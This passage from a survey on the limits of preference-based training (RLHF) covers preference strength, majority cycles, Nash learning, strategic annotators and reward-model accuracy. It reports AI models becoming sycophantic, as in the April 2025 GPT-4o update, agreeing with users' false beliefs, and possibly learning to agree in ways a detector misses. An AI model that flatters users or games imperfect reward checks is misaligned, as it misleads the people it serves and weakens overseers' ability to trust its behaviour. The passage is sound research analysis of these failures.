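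The strength of preferences also matters across prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style of two answers, so the second wins two comparisons to one. They prove that no algorithm that uses only labels of which answer is preferred can always select the model the developer would prefer. Training still trades off performance on some prompts against others. In one DPO run they followed, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the test prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

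Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and to fit the gap between the two responses' scores to that amount. Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained with ordinary DPO. Part of that advantage comes from the choice of test, because only the first model was trained on payment amounts. But the models trained on amounts also did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on preferences.

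Money is an imperfect measure of how much something matters to different people. A student who needs a Pell Grant may have little money to offer for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which reduces the effect of wealth but also removes real differences in how much annotators care overall. They avoid part of this problem by treating the developer's preference as the one to satisfy.

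### Majorities can go in circles

Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can give the majority's choice the higher score in all three pairs.

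Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. When they randomly chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the choices produced a cycle. If at least three annotators rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it quickly approaches 1 as responses are added. A bound of the same form holds when some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the weights that determine these tendencies stay within fixed limits.

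The theorem gives weaker support than it seems to for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. Its rankings come from the Plackett-Luce model, in which the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so a reward model could match those shares perfectly. The cycles appear because the theorem treats a small panel as if it were the whole population, and a larger panel would remove them unless the responses were tied. Cycles that reflect lasting differences between groups, as in the example with three equal groups, are a more serious problem, and how common they are among language model responses is an empirical question.

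One way to handle cycles is to do without scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\Pr(\pi\text{ beats }\pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. With three equal groups, it gives each response a third of the time. If it gave one response more often than the others, the other side could gain by choosing the response that beats it.

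Munos and colleagues show that the game's outcome is also more stable. In their example, the preferences of three types of people together form a cycle. When the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the resulting policy gives the three responses almost equal probabilities. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty would instead always give the same response, and a tiny change in the population would switch it to a different one. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of game to diffusion models.

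Nash learning has a better distortion guarantee too. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion possible in their model, however the developer chooses the pairs and however far the KL limit lets the policy move. For RLHF without a KL limit, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of that figure:

| Range of each person's scores, $s$ | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
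|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for RLHF may be lower than the figure in the last column, but for large $s$ it is at least about $s$, twice the figure for Nash learning. The same result applies to Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from users with very different tasks, so its top-ranked language model could be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

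Nash learning does not improve the outcome in the original 60/40 example with decisive annotators. With only two responses, the equilibrium is always the majority's favourite, here A, so the average effect is still −1.3.

A developer could instead train a separate model for each group, or let users choose. This requires data that distinguish the groups. If A beats B in 60% of anonymous comparisons, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may be undecided and pick A 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of estimators, even infinitely many anonymous comparisons can't generally reveal how much people's score gaps vary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that calls for three-way comparisons for the same reason.

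Slightly richer questions help a lot. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) discusses repeating questions and letting annotators abstain. In the example, people asked twice would give the same answer every time if they had fixed views, but only 52% of the time if they were undecided.

Asking people for the best of three responses can also distinguish cases that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of people prefer either of two similar responses, A and A′, to B, and the other half prefer B to both. Everyone chooses between A and A′ at random, so every pair splits 50–50. The pairs would split the same way if everyone found all three responses equally good. But in that case each response would win a third of three-way choices, while here B wins half and A and A′ win a quarter each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model with normally distributed preferences,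 best-of-three choices are enough to recover the correlations between preferences for different responses, such as A and A′, and pairwise choices are not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without asking annotators new questions. They train a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's HH data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both gave the unsafe response a higher score on 25% of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This approach makes a policy cautious where people disagree, but it cannot recover how strongly they feel because it uses the same comparisons.

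### Annotators may have reasons to misreport

We have assumed so far that annotators answer sincerely. But annotators who care what the model will do, and have some idea how training uses their labels, may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count has long been known to be vulnerable to this kind of misreporting.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators. Response A is worth 0.5 to each, while response B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both report honestly, A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike the feature that the second values, which lowers the first annotator's reported value for A to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the policy switches to B. The first annotator gains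 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

Unlike a poisoner, a strategic annotator wants a better policy for themselves and doesn't intend to damage the model. But for one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single strategic annotator makes the policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which the group gets at most $1/k$ of the value of the best policy, or 5% for 20 annotators. They treat training as an election and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.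 Either kind of rule can serve the group badly, because that voter may want something worthless to everyone else, or both options may be bad.

The theorem allows annotators to have any preferences, and more is possible when those preferences are restricted. The proposed remedy fits separate reward parameters to each annotator's labels and takes the median for each feature. Suppose the fitted values for one feature are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 across five annotators. If the last annotator changes their labels so that the 3 becomes 100, the average rises from 1 to 20.4, but the median stays at 1. Because each annotator's parameters are only estimates, the method then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all medians consistent with the data.

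What an annotator can gain by misreporting is then at most of the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator. The factor $\kappa$ measures how well that annotator's comparisons cover every policy that could result, including bad ones, since a false report might lead to any of them. If annotators report honestly, the group's shortfall is at most of the order of

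$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

with another coverage factor on the second term. Ignoring constants and coverage, 100 annotators and 10 features give a first term of 0.32, and the second term takes a million comparisons per annotator to fall as low. The theorem also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is unrealistic for features such as length and detail.

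Using the median also brings back the problem of preference strength. The guarantee relies on the median of the annotators' parameters approaching their average as more people join. In the 60/40 example, the median effect of choosing A is +0.5 and the average is −1.3. The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how extreme a report is, but this means it also ignores how much a minority stands to lose.

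How much this matters depends on who supplies the labels. A contractor who is paid by the hour and sees a random selection of pairs has little reason to care about the final policy and little idea how other people are voting. Users rating a product they rely on have more reason to care, as do organised groups with a political or commercial interest. Asking annotators how much they would pay may make the problem worse if they never have to pay, since they lose nothing by exaggerating.

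### A label does not record the reason

Suppose annotators prefer one response to another because it explains something more clearly, but it also flatters the user more. The label is correct, but it doesn't show whether they chose the response for its clarity or its flattery. With linear scores, let $q$ be the quality of the explanation and $t$ the amount of flattery, so that the score is $\theta_q q+\theta_t t$. If the responses in each compared pair differ by the same amount in $q$ as in $t$, the data determine only the sum $\theta_q+\theta_t$. A reward model may therefore give flattery positive weight, and the policy can then raise its score by flattering the user without explaining anything better.

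According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. One of the update's changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

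This is only indirect evidence about comparisons, because a thumbs-up rates a single response and OpenAI had changed several things at once. But comparisons did play a part in the decision to release the new model. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at measures that included their choices between responses shown side by side. The results looked good, and the company released the model although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The users' feedback may have been sincere, since people can enjoy a reply that serves them badly.

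Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on comparisons makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Since RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is higher among responses that agree with the user than among those that correct the user. For example, if the starting model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing responses all score 1 higher than correcting ones, the trained model agrees 65% of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

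Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, when the researchers sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose with the number of samples. On the other prompts, the same selection made the model more truthful. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake, depending on what the annotators rewarded.

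They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 brings agreement back to 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But this penalty leaves the original 20% in place, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

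*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a more general version of the problem. Preference datasets usually contain responses from the model under training, so the model's tendencies affect which responses annotators compare. If its better responses also tend to have an unwanted trait, annotators who judge only quality will keep choosing responses with that trait. Training then makes the trait more common, even though no annotator preferred it and every label was correct.

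In the main experiment, an irrelevant habit rose from 19% of responses to nearly all of them under both PPO and DPO. Other traits, including brand promotion and political propaganda, also became more common when the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses. In a survey, people more often chose the responses with the habit, as the AI judge had. The habit did not spread when responses with and without it were about equally good.

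Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained their models to link the trait with quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Weaker ones probably do, since longer answers are often more complete and agreeable ones often more polite. In the study's tests, a slight advantage in quality was enough to triple the share of responses with the trait.

A developer can try to separate the trait from quality by collecting pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the trait, or by asking for written reasons. That could correct the reward model but might not be enough. Four public reward models preferred responses without the trait when the content was otherwise similar, but selecting the policy's highest-scoring responses still made the trait more common, because its good responses were the ones that had it. The policy also has to learn to write good responses without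 the trait. Three existing methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the trait from spreading or slowed it but clearly reduced quality. These methods don't require knowing which trait is unwanted, whereas collecting matched pairs works only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

### An accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Developers often judge a reward model by the share of test comparisons it gets right. Even a model that gets nearly all of them right can make mistakes at the top of its ranking, and training pushes the policy toward the responses ranked there.

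Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's responses has a serious flaw that makes its true score 5 points lower than the rest. Few comparisons include such a response, and the reward model scores it 5 points higher than the rest. If the test pairs come from the starting model, only 0.2% of them pair a flawed response with a sound one, so the reward model can still be right on 99.8% of pairs. At $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of a flawed response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The trained policy then gives flawed responses 96% of the time. Its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, is at least 4.8 points.

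A stronger KL penalty lowers the share of flawed responses, to 13% at $\beta=1$. A low enough error rate would also work, but at $\beta=0.5$, keeping flawed responses below 1% in the trained policy requires a starting model that produces at most about one in 2.2 million. The required rate falls exponentially as the reward model's mistake grows or $\beta$ shrinks, so no fixed accuracy on test pairs puts a useful limit on the policy's regret.

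Differences between people can cause the same failure even with unlimited honest labels. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses. In a version with concrete numbers, 97% of people score A at 1, B at 0 and C at 5, and the other 3% score B at 5 and A and C at 0. Most people prefer A to B, and A's average score is 0.97 compared with 0.15 for B. Both usually lose to C, but B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%, because the 3% strongly prefer B to C.

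If only one comparison in a thousand is between A and B, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B slightly above A, though it matches the majority on the other 99.9% of comparisons. This error does no harm if the policy can give C, but it matters if the starting model almost never writes anything like C, so that the KL penalty rules C out. That leaves A and B, and with a weak enough penalty, training moves the policy almost entirely to B, which is more than six times worse on average. In a similar example where scores range up to 10, B can be 500 times worse. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the responses that the policy could give.

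*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that orders every response correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy currently writes. The differences are too small for the policy to learn from quickly. Accuracy on comparisons can't reveal this problem because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

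Online RLHF partly solves the problem of rare flaws. Once the policy gives flawed responses 96% of the time, almost every new comparison includes one, and annotators can correct the reward model, but only if they recognise the flaw.

### Annotators cannot rank what they cannot evaluate

A comparison measures which response seems better to the annotator. Suppose two responses each offer a proof, and the one that reads more smoothly has a subtle gap. If 10% of annotators notice the gap and the other 90% choose the smoother proof, a neutral starting policy trained with $\beta=0.5$ ends up favouring the wrong proof by 81 to 1, as it would with any 90% win rate. Collecting ten times as many labels would only estimate the 90% more precisely, and taking a majority vote would make the result worse. Checking the annotators' honesty or consistency wouldn't help either, because they sincerely reported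 what they believe.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes of this kind may contribute to sycophancy. An annotator who shares a user's misconception tends to prefer the response that agrees with it. They conjecture that the effect is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, but they haven't tested this. Having different people do the two jobs, as Rando and Tramèr propose, would help with personal misconceptions but not with common ones.

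When a program can check the answer, verifiable rewards avoid the problem. In other cases, developers can give annotators more time, hire experts, or have a model point out possible errors before a person decides. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models. Such feedback avoids some human biases, but a rule can leave out something important and a judging model can miss the same subtle gap. To check for this, developers still need some cases with known answers.
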